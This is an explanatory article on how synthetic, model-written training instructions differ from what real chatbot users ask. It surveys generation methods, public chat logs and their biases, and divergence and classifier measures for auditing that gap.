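# Gaps between synthetic instructions and what real users ask

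## How models came to write the instructions that train other models

An instruction, or prompt, is what the user side of a conversation asks a language model to do, in one or more messages. To teach a model how to behave, developers of chat assistants give it requests and demonstrate, rank or score the responses, which takes a very large number of instructions. People wrote the first collections, but language models write a large part of the newer ones. Researchers call the instructions that models write synthetic.

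Synthetic instructions are cheap to produce in large numbers, but they can differ from what people type into a chatbot in wording, in how much they leave out, in the mix of tasks and in harmful content. This matters for alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers and users intend, because a model that behaves well on its training instructions may behave differently on the ones users give it. A difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

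### Where instructions enter training

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually through some combination of three stages.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair each instruction with a response and train the model to reproduce that response. In preference training, they pair each instruction with two or more responses and a judgement of which is better. They can use the judgements to train a reward model that predicts a response's score, or to adjust the assistant directly so that the preferred response becomes more likely than the other (direct preference optimization, or DPO). For reinforcement learning, developers need only the instruction and a way to score the outcome. The model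 writes a response, a reward model or a checking program scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The usual objective for reinforcement learning with a reward model is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)} \right]$$

Here *x* is an instruction, *y* the model's response and *r* the reward. The second term penalises the model π for drifting from its fine-tuned starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *D* is the distribution of instructions, meaning how often each kind occurs. The whole quantity is an average over *D*, so kinds of request missing from *D* contribute nothing and those that occur too often get too much weight.

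Newer recipes score answers differently but still depend on prompts that developers supply. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA describes a stage in which the model answers prompts from datasets that the developers assembled across several domains, and a specialised teacher model scores every token of each answer. For the teacher that handles formatting and document extraction, another model, gpt-oss-120b, generated all the seed data.

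### Customers and contractors

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a fine-tuned GPT-3 and a forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained in all three stages on instructions from people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how these came from customers and contractors. Customers typed their prompts into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, and OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it could train on those prompts. OpenAI needed the contractors' prompts to train a first version because customers seldom sent instruction-like prompts to plain GPT-3. It asked the contractors for arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and prompts to match use cases from the waiting list for its programming interface.

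Customers supplied a larger share of the prompts at each stage. Contractors supplied 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts for supervised fine-tuning. Customers supplied 26,584 of the 33,207 for the reward model and all 31,144 for reinforcement learning.

Even here, contractors paid to invent requests wrote differently from customers with real ones. The median contractor prompt was 324 tokens long, and the median customer prompt was 67. Some of that gap probably comes from format, since the researchers assembled many contractor prompts from an instruction plus worked examples. The researchers also filtered the customer prompts. They removed prompts that shared a long opening, capped each user at 200, dropped prompts with personal information, and told labelers to skip any whose task was very unclear. That last rule excluded some of the vague requests that a deployed model has to answer.

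The alternative at the time was to train on public collections of natural language processing (NLP) tasks, rephrased as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two of these, FLAN and T0, with about a million examples each, and had labelers compare the results on customer prompts. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons against a model fine-tuned on OpenAI's own demonstrations, and the T0 model won 26.8%. They give two explanations. First, researchers build public NLP tasks so that a program can grade them, which favours classification and question answering, but those made up only about 18% of customer use, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, it is difficult to make such collections as varied as the inputs users care about. The comparison somewhat favours OpenAI's data, because its training and test prompts came from the same source, but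 it also shows that matching the training prompts to real use helps a lot.

### Ways of generating instructions

Few developers outside OpenAI had customers to draw on. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, replaced them with GPT-3 itself and 175 seed tasks, which the researchers and their labmates wrote. The procedure runs in a loop:

1. Draw eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two model-written, and show them to GPT-3 as examples to continue.
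2. Have GPT-3 decide whether each new instruction is a classification task, then write an input (where one is needed) and an output for it.
3. Discard an instruction if its word overlap with any existing one reaches 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, if it contains words such as "image" or "graph", or if it is too long or too short.
4. Add the survivors to the pool and repeat.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions, averaging 15.9 words each. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and judged that 92% described a valid task, but that the instruction, input and output were all valid in only 54%.

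Two choices make this set less like real use. The seeds are requests that people in a university laboratory thought of. Users also send near-identical requests all the time, but the overlap filter removes near-duplicates, so the set cannot reflect how common each request is. Alpaca, a 2023 Stanford dataset, kept the scheme but used a different model to write the instructions. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Alpaca's 52,000 instruction-response pairs were generated by text-davinci-003 from 175 seed tasks. That model belonged to the InstructGPT line, so an assistant was now writing the requests as well as answering them.

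Evol-Instruct, which the developers of the WizardLM models introduced the same year, has a model rewrite existing instructions to make them harder. The rewriting prompt may call for an extra constraint, a more specific term in place of a general one, or more steps of reasoning, and the model can then rewrite the result again. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) class Evol-Instruct with Self-Instruct as a prompt-based method in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*. In Evol-Instruct, the prompt mostly determines how the instructions change, and each round tends to make them longer and more fully specified, whereas a person can ask for something very hard in five words.

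Ding and colleagues went on to generate whole conversations for UltraChat, a dataset of about 1.5 million dialogues between two copies of ChatGPT, one playing the user. It contains no human queries. For factual questions, they had ChatGPT list 30 broad topics, split each into 30 to 50 subtopics, write ten questions per subtopic and then write ten more from each question. For writing tasks, they listed 20 types of text and fed about 80% of the resulting instructions back to ChatGPT for more detail, much as in Evol-Instruct. The topic mix therefore follows an outline, and each subtopic gets its ten questions regardless of how often people ask about it.

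UltraChat also shows how a model's habits as an assistant can affect the user turns it writes. The model playing the user tended to start acting as the assistant when it was given only the conversation so far. To counter this, the researchers used prompts that assigned it various personalities and, for writing tasks, reminded it of the purpose of the dialogue. They also deleted excessively polite phrases such as "Thank you" to make the user turns more realistic. They based these deletions on their own sense of how users talk and report no comparison with logged conversations.

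Developers use personas to add variety. They put a short description of an imagined person, such as a nurse on night shifts, into the generating prompt and ask for a maths problem or coding task to suit that person. Using thousands of descriptions produces tasks with thousands of settings. But the template determines the kind of task, so the nurse poses an algebra problem whether or not a real nurse would bring one to a chatbot.

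Magpie, a method from 2024, uses neither seeds nor a prompt asking for instructions. Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format, with a marker that opens the user's turn. When an aligned model is given only that marker, it continues with a plausible user message, which the developer saves and then has the model answer. These messages depend on the writer model's own training, including the instructions its developers chose, so differences between one lab's data and real use can pass into another lab's data. In practice, developers mix methods. *Grove MoE* (2025) started with one to two million examples from human annotators and open-source material, generated new prompts using Magpie's approach, and used a model to judge every response for quality and relevance.

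The most recent approach derives instructions from documents. For *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) gathered about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, search engines, forums and existing instruction sets. They removed harmful queries with an automatic classifier and used a small model to turn the rest into about 18 million templates, with a labelled blank wherever a query named something specific. A search index then matched each web document with six templates. A second small model filled the blanks from the document and wrote an answer, copying at least 80% of it from the document. A judge model scored each pair of instruction and answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept pairs that scored at least 4.

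Because the templates come largely from human queries, they keep much of the original phrasing. However, the first filter removes harmful requests, and the matching step keeps a request only if some document can both fill it in and answer it, which excludes much of what people ask about their own lives. The topics also depend on which web pages are available. The researchers adjusted for one feature, complexity, by sampling templates to match real chat queries.

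Patel and colleagues used over a billion such pairs for pre-training. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a fully synthetic recipe with no separate post-training, because the pre-training corpus already contains instruction-following. When developers work this way, synthetic instructions shape a model from the first step of training.

### What open recipes use now

Leading companies publish little about their training prompts, so the evidence comes from open models. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the most detailed account, listing the prompts dataset by dataset. The clearest sign of real use in those lists is WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. The shares below are calculated from the published counts for a reasoning model (Think) and a plain chat model (Instruct).

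| Training stage | All prompts | From WildChat | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, supervised fine-tuning (7B model) | 2,268,468 | 83,054 | 3.7% |
| Think, DPO | 200,000 | 40,701 | 20.4% |
| Think, reinforcement learning | 104,869 | 7,129 | 6.8% |
| Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | 2,152,112 | 302,406 | 14.1% |
| Instruct, DPO | 259,922 | 30,248 | 11.6% |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 171,950 | 18,761 | 10.9% |

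The first row counts some prompts many times, once for each response. The reinforcement learning rows are minimums because those sets also sample an older collection, Tülu 3, that includes some WildChat prompts.

Synthetic prompts make up at least roughly 26% of the Instruct fine-tuning set in *Olmo 3*, nearly twice the WildChat share. This estimate counts 254,936 prompts from persona methods, 107,270 from a coding set made with Evol-Instruct, and about 200,000 from tool-use conversations with simulated users. It is a lower bound because several other sets also contain model-written prompts, and no table in the paper separates human prompts from synthetic ones. Much of the remainder is puzzles, science questions and public NLP tasks, including 89,981 prompts from FLAN.

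The developers also trimmed the real prompts. They removed or thinned out plain greetings and requests for images, and in one reinforcement learning set they limited each fictional character to ten appearances (one, Natsuki, had 1,284). They capped WildChat at 35% of the preference mix, saying that anyone who read its prompts for a month would do the same. For reinforcement learning, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the Tülu 3 samples for clarity. These are reasonable product decisions, but each one moves the training set further from what users actually typed. Real prompts had proved useful in a trial on an earlier model, where adding WildChat to a base mix raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat, from 5.8 to 19.2, while no other addition raised it above 6.8.

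NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) relies more on chat logs for its conversation data. A little over 40% of its general chat data, or 4.6 million samples, uses prompts from WildChat and LMSYS, another public chat log. About 700,000 more samples are conversations between two copies of gpt-oss-120b, one of them playing the user. Log-based samples make up roughly a sixth of the approximately 27 million samples across all domains. These figures count samples, and one prompt can yield several. In both recipes, identifiable chat-log prompts are a minority of the whole, and models write nearly all the responses.

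Developers seldom check how closely the synthetic part resembles the real part. Zhang and colleagues found that most evaluations of generated data measure how well a model performs after training on it, and that ways of examining the data directly remain underdeveloped.

### One need, written two ways

The two messages below are invented examples. The first is written as a hurried user might write it, and the second as a model might if asked for a realistic request.

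> landlord wont give deposit back its been 2 months

> I moved out of my rented flat in Leeds two months ago, and my landlord has still not returned my £900 deposit, even though I left the property in good condition. Please explain the steps I can take to recover the money, and draft a polite but firm letter to the landlord of no more than 200 words.

Two of the differences that an audit has to measure are visible in the pair, and two appear only across whole datasets:

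- The wording differs. The first message has nine words, no punctuation and two missing apostrophes, and it never actually asks for anything. The second has nearly sixty words in finished sentences, with a "please".
- The first message leaves out the country, the sum, the state of the flat and the kind of help wanted. It is an underspecified request, one that omits information needed to know what would satisfy the user.
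- The mix of tasks, topics and languages depends on how often people bring a problem like this one to a chatbot, compared with code, homework or role-play.
- Harmful and sensitive requests vary in frequency, type and phrasing, and developers often handle them separately. The 4,000 safety samples in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, for example, take their prompts from collections made for safety work and not from the chat logs.

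## Choosing a record of real use to compare with

To judge how far synthetic instructions differ from real use, an auditor needs a chat log, a record of conversations people had with a deployed model. Several logs are public, but none is a random sample of AI users. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that users select themselves into these logs by choosing a platform, accepting terms that allow others to release their conversations, and in some cases publishing a link.

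### How the public logs came about

WildChat comes from two free chatbots, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that researchers hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models and datasets. Visitors needed no account but had to accept a data-sharing agreement and confirm it a second time before they could type (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, *WildChat*, 2024). Before releasing the data, the researchers used automatic tools to replace names, phone numbers and similar details. They also hashed the IP addresses, turning each into a code that still shows which conversations share an address. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) warns on the dataset's page that most users are developers or work in IT, and that anonymity may encourage conversations people would avoid on a site that requires registration.

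A later release extends WildChat to July 2025. Its dataset card, *WildChat 4.8M Full*, lists 4,804,190 collected conversations. The maintainers deleted about 61,000 that a moderation tool had flagged as sexual content involving minors. They release the remaining 4.7 million only to people who justify their need for toxic data. The open version, which also has "4.8M" in its name, holds about 3.2 million because it omits every conversation that either of two classifiers flagged as toxic. It therefore lacks most of the harmful requests an auditor might want to study.

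Other logs come from sites where people compare models. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models on the site of LMSYS, the group that made the Vicuna chat model. Vicuna received the most conversations because it was the default. The same site ran Chatbot Arena, where a user reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. LMSYS (2023) released 33,000 of these conversations with their votes, after trying to remove any that contained personal information. The Arena's later operator, LMArena (2025), released about 140,000 more. Each row of that release is one vote, and a user can vote repeatedly in one conversation (118 times in the longest case), so counting rows gives long conversations too much weight.

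The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, which asks visitors only to tick a consent box. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) warn in *compar:IA* that people on such sites may type short, simplified prompts to test the models instead of getting something done. Visitors also know that the government may publish what they type, so they tend to hold back work-related and confidential requests. Schools use the site heavily, and one national digital-skills programme was expected to bring more than 1.5 million students to it in 2026. Before publication, a language model screens conversations for personal data, and the maintainers drop every conversation in which it finds any, about 5% of the total.

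ShareGPT was a site where users posted their own ChatGPT conversations. Vicuna's developers downloaded these conversations as training data, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Several versions of the data now circulate. One common version splits long conversations into pieces that fit a model's input limit, so what looks like an opening message may come from the middle of a conversation.

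To build *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for the addresses of conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. These users saw no research notice when they typed, which may make their messages more natural. But they later chose which conversations to share, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this favours conversations the users considered appropriate or valuable. ChatGPT supplies 72% of the dataset and Claude under 1%.

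Anthropic's HH-RLHF is human-written but hardly counts as real use. Crowdworkers wrote it under two sets of instructions (Suh and Chang, 2026, *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*). Some held open-ended conversations and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. Others tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one. The harmful requests are therefore attacks written on assignment, and their frequency depends on how Anthropic divided the work between the two tasks.

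The last column below gives the share of English conversations in which Suh and Chang found redaction marks, the placeholders for personal details.

| Log | Size | Dates | Who wrote the messages | Redaction marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M | 1,039,785 conversations | April 2023 to April 2024 | Users of free chatbots | 0.8% |
| WildChat-4.8M, open version | 3,199,860 conversations | April 2023 to July 2025 | Users of free chatbots, and programs | 1.3% |
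| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 conversations | April to August 2023 | People trying out models | 28.2% |
| Arena, 2025 release | 135,634 votes | April to July 2025 | People comparing models | None found |
| ShareGPT | About 77,000 to 94,000 records | Up to 2023 | ChatGPT users who posted conversations | None found |
| ShareChat | 142,808 conversations | April 2023 to October 2025 | Users who shared a link | 50.2% |
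| compar:IA | Over 600,000 prompts | From October 2024 | French public, including schools | None; whole conversations dropped |
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 records | Up to 2022 | Paid crowdworkers | None found |

### Real use is not one distribution

Suh and Chang tested whether they could identify which dataset a conversation came from using only the user's text. They took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven datasets, all those in the table except compar:IA. They removed duplicates, stock prompts and redaction marks, and replaced every response with the same placeholder. They ran the conversations through a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trained a linear classifier on its internal representations to identify the source. The classifier was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

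The classifier could distinguish even closely related logs. In tests on pairs, where guessing gives 50%, it scored 62.8% on the two WildChat releases, 77.4% on LMSYS-Chat-1M and the Arena data, and 86.8% on ShareGPT and ShareChat. On a three-way test with WildChat-1M, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat, it scored 72.5% with all the user's messages and 68.8% with only the first. With only the numbers of turns and words, it scored 38.8%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance, so message length explains little of the classifier's accuracy.

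The logs might differ only because people bring different tasks to different sites. To check, Suh and Chang had a model label conversations from three logs by task, topic and type of follow-up. For each pair of logs, they then selected subsets with the same share of every category and the same average length, and trained new classifiers on those subsets.

| Pair | Accuracy before matching | Accuracy after matching |
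|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.7% | 74.9% |
| WildChat-1M and ShareGPT | 86.2% | 83.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT | 83.4% | 77.4% |

Most of the difference remains after matching. Some of what remains may come from subject matter, because the labels are broad (nine tasks and nine topics) and the matching does not equalise combinations of them. Even so, two sets of instructions can agree on every category in a summary table and still be easy to tell apart.

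Matching conversations by classifier score and ignoring the labels worked better. When Suh and Chang did this, the gap between the task mixes of LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT fell from 13.05 percentage points to 1.57. Two random halves of the same log differ by about 1.27 points.

These differences carry over into trained user models, which learn from the user turns of a log to play the user's side of a conversation. Suh and Chang trained one user model on each dataset. They then compared the models in pairs, giving both the same goals from a third dataset and having each talk to the same assistant. A classifier trained only on real conversations could tell which log a user model had learned from with 59.3% to 75.1% accuracy, depending on the pair. A classifier trained on the simulated conversations reached 62.9% to 91.5%.

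The choice of log also affected how well an assistant scored. Each user model presented 100 school maths problems to two assistants, Qwen2.5-14B and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, revealing each problem over several short messages. Qwen solved 9.6% with the WildChat-1M user and 26.8% with the ShareChat user. The two assistants were about equal with the WildChat-1M user (9.6% for Qwen and 10.0% for Llama), but Qwen was well ahead with the ShareGPT user (24.8% to 14.4%). A developer who tested with only one simulated user could conclude either that the larger model was better or that the two performed about the same.

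On each log, the user model trained on that log predicted the users' messages better than the other six did, and Suh and Chang measured how much is lost by using a model trained on a different log. For logs *A* and *B*, they define the transfer gap as

$$\Delta_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(L_{A \to B} - L_{B \to B}) + (L_{B \to A} - L_{A \to A})\right]$$

where $L_{A \to B}$ is the average prediction error per token of a user model trained on *A* and tested on *B*. Across the 21 pairs of logs, the gap rose with classifier accuracy (correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 for two base models). So the classifier gives a cheap forecast of how badly a user model will transfer. It can also pick training data. When the researchers drew conversations from six logs to imitate the seventh, choosing those that the classifier rated most like the target beat choosing at random. For three of the seven targets, half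 as much selected data did better than the full amount of random data.

The study covers only English, and it cannot show which log is most representative or which part of the collection process causes the differences. Its results still suggest that an audit needs to compare a synthetic set with several logs. The accuracy with which a classifier separates one log from another also gives a baseline for judging synthetic sets. If a classifier separates a synthetic set from WildChat 79% of the time, that alone does not show the set to be artificial, because classifiers separate LMSYS-Chat-1M from WildChat about as well.

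### WildChat against a mainstream user base

Without access to a company's own user data, researchers can only compare public logs with one another. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had that access at Microsoft and compared WildChat-4.8M with Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. They sampled about 175,000 conversations from April to September 2024 to represent overall use. Their second sample contained every conversation of 11,905 users, chosen to include people active on anywhere from one day to more than fifty.

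Heavy Copilot users write more complex messages than occasional users and bring more professional and creative work. They did so from early on, so practice does not explain the difference. WildChat conversations are closer to those of heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson measured the distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Between WildChat and Copilot users active on ten days or fewer, it was 0.34 for the purpose of conversations and 0.28 for their subject. For users active on 26 days or more, it was 0.26 and 0.19. Even people who used WildChat only a few times asked about programming and creative writing at high rates.

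Copilot is not a neutral standard either. People reach it through a search engine, and at the start of the study 62.4% of its conversations were simple factual lookups. Six months later that share had fallen to 49.2%, mainly because new users arrived with different habits. A log can therefore go out of date as new users join, even if existing users keep the same habits.

Hicke and Tomlinson also found that much of the later WildChat traffic comes from programs that send the same prompt again and again with new text inserted. From September 2024, these programs cause huge spikes in the number of conversations per day. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations shared its first 500 characters, and found that 774 templates make up 39% of the open release. The most common template, with 200,698 copies, sets up a chatbot persona for a gaming group. The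 third most common, with 44,020, asks the model to generate synthetic data.

This templated traffic distorts simple statistics. Zhao and colleagues report an average user message of 296 tokens in the first WildChat release, while Yan and colleagues report 1,993 in the open 4.8M version. An auditor who used the later figure would conclude that real users' prompts are far longer than synthetic ones. Hicke and Tomlinson still found unexplained spikes after removing the templates, so they cut the log off at September 2024. Developers whose models will serve other people's programs have reason to keep the templated traffic, but they should analyse it separately from chat.

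### What providers' own logs add

Companies with popular chatbots have much better records. They can draw random samples of their users, including people who would never visit Hugging Face, and follow an account across devices. WildChat has only hashed IP addresses to tell users apart, so it can count several people on one network as one user or one person as many.

Outsiders see these logs only as summaries. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The first two each cover about a million conversations, and Microsoft's covers about 200,000. In all three, a model sorted the conversations into categories of work, and the companies published results by category. The level of detail varies, and *Who Uses AI?* (2026) uses OpenAI's occupational figures only as a rough reference because they cover broad groups of occupations rather than individual ones.

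Privacy is the main reason for this. Users did not agree to publication, and conversations can identify people even after names are removed. Hicke and Tomlinson worked on scrubbed data in secure storage and reported only averages over more than 200 users. They gave some Copilot measures, such as sentence length, only relative to a starting day, which keeps the absolute values private. Commercial interest may be another reason. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent reports by two AI companies do not mention erotic content, which is common in WildChat, and argues that companies have little financial reason to be forthright.

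An outside auditor can use published summaries of real use to check a synthetic set's mix of tasks, if the categories match. The auditor needs the messages themselves to compare wording or the details that requests leave out.

### Picking and cleaning a reference log

The following procedure combines the steps these researchers took with precautions that their results suggest.

1. **Match the population.** A developer with a deployed product should start with its own log, if its users' consent allows. Others should take at least two public logs with different methods of collection, such as WildChat and ShareChat, and add compar:IA for French. WildChat records each user's country, so it can also supply national samples: *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) drew 37,845 conversations from it. At least one log should have played no part in making the synthetic set. FineInstructions, for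 example, took some of its templates from chat logs, so comparing it with those same logs would flatter it.

2. **Fix the dates.** For WildChat, the safest period ends before September 2024. Newer material is scarcer, and the maintainers of *sharetrawl*, a weekly extension of ShareChat with 244,484 conversations by September 2026, estimate that public logs run 6 to 12 months behind live traffic. Comparing an old log with a recent one shows how much of a gap could be due to age.

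3. **Rebuild the conversations.** Suh and Chang kept only the longest record from each Arena session, so that a user who voted ten times counted once. WildChat also contains some empty messages, because its interface allowed people to send them.

4. **Remove duplicates and boilerplate, but keep the counts.** Suh and Chang deleted exact repeats and any prompt whose opening contained a seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times in the log. This is strict, since many people might independently begin a request with the same seven words. Hicke and Tomlinson's 500-character rule is safer for studying wording, because hardly anyone retypes that much text exactly. For studying how often people ask for something, genuine repeats must stay in, and only automated ones should go.

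5. **Limit heavy users.** Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found that WildChat users settle into fixed phrasings within a few sessions. In the subset they studied, 2,032 long-term users produced 59,017 of 211,414 sessions, so a small group's habits can pass for general ones. A cap on conversations per hashed address reduces this. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped addresses with more than 161 conversations, or with more than three countries, states or languages.

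6. **Treat redaction the same way on both sides.** Restoring the marks raised Suh and Chang's three-way accuracy from 72.5% to 78.7%, so a classifier can use them as a shortcut. Deleting them leaves gaps in sentences that a synthetic set will not have. Running the same redaction tool over the synthetic set and then deleting the marks from both avoids this. No cleaning can restore the conversations that LMSYS and compar:IA removed entirely, so requests involving personal details will be too rare in those logs.

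7. **Keep the awkward requests.** For *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), the researchers dropped WildChat conversations that ended in an immediate refusal, along with jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), explicit requests and inputs too ambiguous to classify. That suited a study of failures in ordinary exchanges. In a reference log, it would remove many of the harmful and vague requests that synthetic sets are most likely to lack.

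8. **Record what each step removes.** Suh and Chang started with 1,672,053 English conversations from WildChat-4.8M and had 225,212 left after removing duplicates, templates and overlap with other logs. With losses that large, the cleaning rules can affect a comparison as much as the choice of log, so it is worth repeating the main measurements under a looser set of rules.

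## Measuring how far two sets of instructions differ

An auditor can compare a cleaned chat log with a synthetic set in two ways. The first is to sort both sets into types of request and compare how common each type is. The second is to train a model to tell the sets apart, or to train it on one set and test how well it predicts the other. Each method misses some differences, and its result means little unless the auditor also applies the method to two sets of real instructions for comparison.

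### Comparing how common each type is

Let $P(c)$ be the share of real instructions that belong to type *c*, and $Q(c)$ the share of synthetic ones. The usual measures of the distance between *P* and *Q* are total variation (TV), Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |P(c)-Q(c)|$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

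$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Total variation is the smallest share of the synthetic set that an auditor would have to replace with other types of request to match the mix of types in the user log. It ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no type in common. It counts missing and surplus requests equally.

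KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, weights each type of request by its share of real use and is large when people often ask for something that the synthetic set rarely contains. Backward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, weights each type by its share of the synthetic set and is large when the set contains many requests that people rarely make. JS divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and reflects both kinds of mismatch.

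Here is an invented example with three types of request:

| Type | Real share | Synthetic share | Part of forward KL | Part of backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.659 | −0.220 |
| Editing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Maths problems | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.161 | 0.805 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.585 |

Total variation is half of 0.4 + 0 + 0.4, or 0.40. The forward KL comes mainly from the synthetic set's shortage of advice requests, and the backward KL from its surplus of maths problems. JS compares each set with the average of the two distributions, which is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The KL divergence from that average is 0.133 for the real shares and 0.117 for the synthetic shares, and JS is the mean of these, 0.125.

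If the generator writes no advice requests and its share of maths problems rises to 0.7, forward KL becomes infinite because the formula divides by zero. Backward KL is 1.36 and JS is 0.33. Lin introduced JS in 1991 to avoid this problem, according to Nielsen's *A family of statistical symmetric divergences based on Jensen's inequality* (2010). Empty categories are common in small datasets, and *GEMCo* (2026), which compares stand-in data with real counselling conversations, uses JS partly because it can handle them. Its other reasons are that JS is the same in both directions and has a fixed maximum, so results from schemes with 7 and 66 categories share a scale.

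That maximum is 0.69 with natural logarithms, as here, and 1 bit with base-2 logarithms. The JS of 0.125 in the example equals 0.18 bits. Some software returns the square root of JS, which would turn the 0.125 into 0.35. An auditor who compares published values has to check which version each researcher used.

### Sorting instructions into labelled categories

The most transparent way to sort instructions into types is to label each one from a fixed list. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, did this for a chatbot at their university faculty. They asked students what questions they had recently needed answered and kept 322. They also had Google's Gemini Notebook generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. Annotators drew up categories from the students' questions, fixed the list, and applied it to both sets.

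The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between the two sets was 0.203 bits. To find out how much of this a small sample could produce by chance, Kucia and Gawlik repeatedly drew 165 synthetic questions and compared each sample with the full synthetic set. The typical divergence was only 0.016 bits.

The categories also show where the two sets differ. Class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the generated ones, while thesis procedures made up 1.2% and 6.3%. The academic calendar accounted for 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the generated ones, which would make forward KL infinite. The students wrote their questions for a survey, so these shares only approximate what they would type into the chatbot.

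Labels miss every difference within a category, as Suh and Chang's matched logs showed. The list of categories also limits what an auditor can find. A list built from real questions may put unfamiliar synthetic questions into "other", and one built from a generator's outline may leave out much of what people ask.

Researchers often label several attributes and average the results, which can hide differences in how the attributes combine. Suppose half the messages in a chat log are short coding requests and half are long writing requests, while in a synthetic set the coding requests are long and the writing requests short. In both sets, half the messages are short and half are coding requests, so JS is zero for length and for task. But the sets share no combination of length and task, so JS over the combinations is at its maximum.

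*Beyond Individual Personas* (Liu, Khaziev and colleagues, 2026) used such an average to compare eight ways of generating dialogues. A model labelled each dialogue on 12 attributes of the user's behaviour, such as politeness, persistence and brevity. The average JS between synthetic and reference dialogues ranged from 0.177 to 0.319, compared with 0.026 between two samples of the reference dialogues. To check whether the result depended on the labelling model, the researchers had two other models relabel the dialogues from the best method, and the average stayed between 0.177 and 0.184. The reference dialogues came from older research collections and Reddit, so the figures do not measure distance from chatbot use.

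### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

A classifier needs no list of categories. The idea of measuring a difference by how well one can separate two samples goes back to the 1950s, according to *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023). Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

1. Take equal numbers of real and synthetic instructions, and label them 0 and 1.
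2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the instructions set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with the range that chance alone would produce.

If the two sets come from the same distribution, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy stays near 50%. With *n* test instructions, that accuracy has a standard deviation of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. For 1,000 test instructions this is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the usual 5% level. For 10,000, the threshold falls to about 50.8%. With datasets as large as those used for training, almost any difference will be statistically significant, so the accuracy itself matters more than whether it is significant.

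Accuracy has a direct link to total variation. The best possible classifier reaches an accuracy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

In the example with three types of request, the best possible classifier would label every advice request real and every maths problem synthetic, guess on editing, and be right 70% of the time. Actual classifiers are less accurate than this, so an accuracy of *a* shows that total variation is at least 2*a* − 1.

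The classifier test picks up any difference between the sets, including differences that do not matter to an audit. If every synthetic instruction ends with a full stop and a line break because of how a developer stored the file, a classifier can reach 100% accuracy without learning anything about the requests. In Suh and Chang's comparison of three chat logs, including the assistants' responses raised accuracy from 72.5% to 94.2%, although the users' messages were the same.

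An accuracy near 50% can also be misleading, because the classifier may just have been too weak to detect a difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that simple classifiers miss complicated patterns, while flexible ones need more training data, which leaves less for testing.

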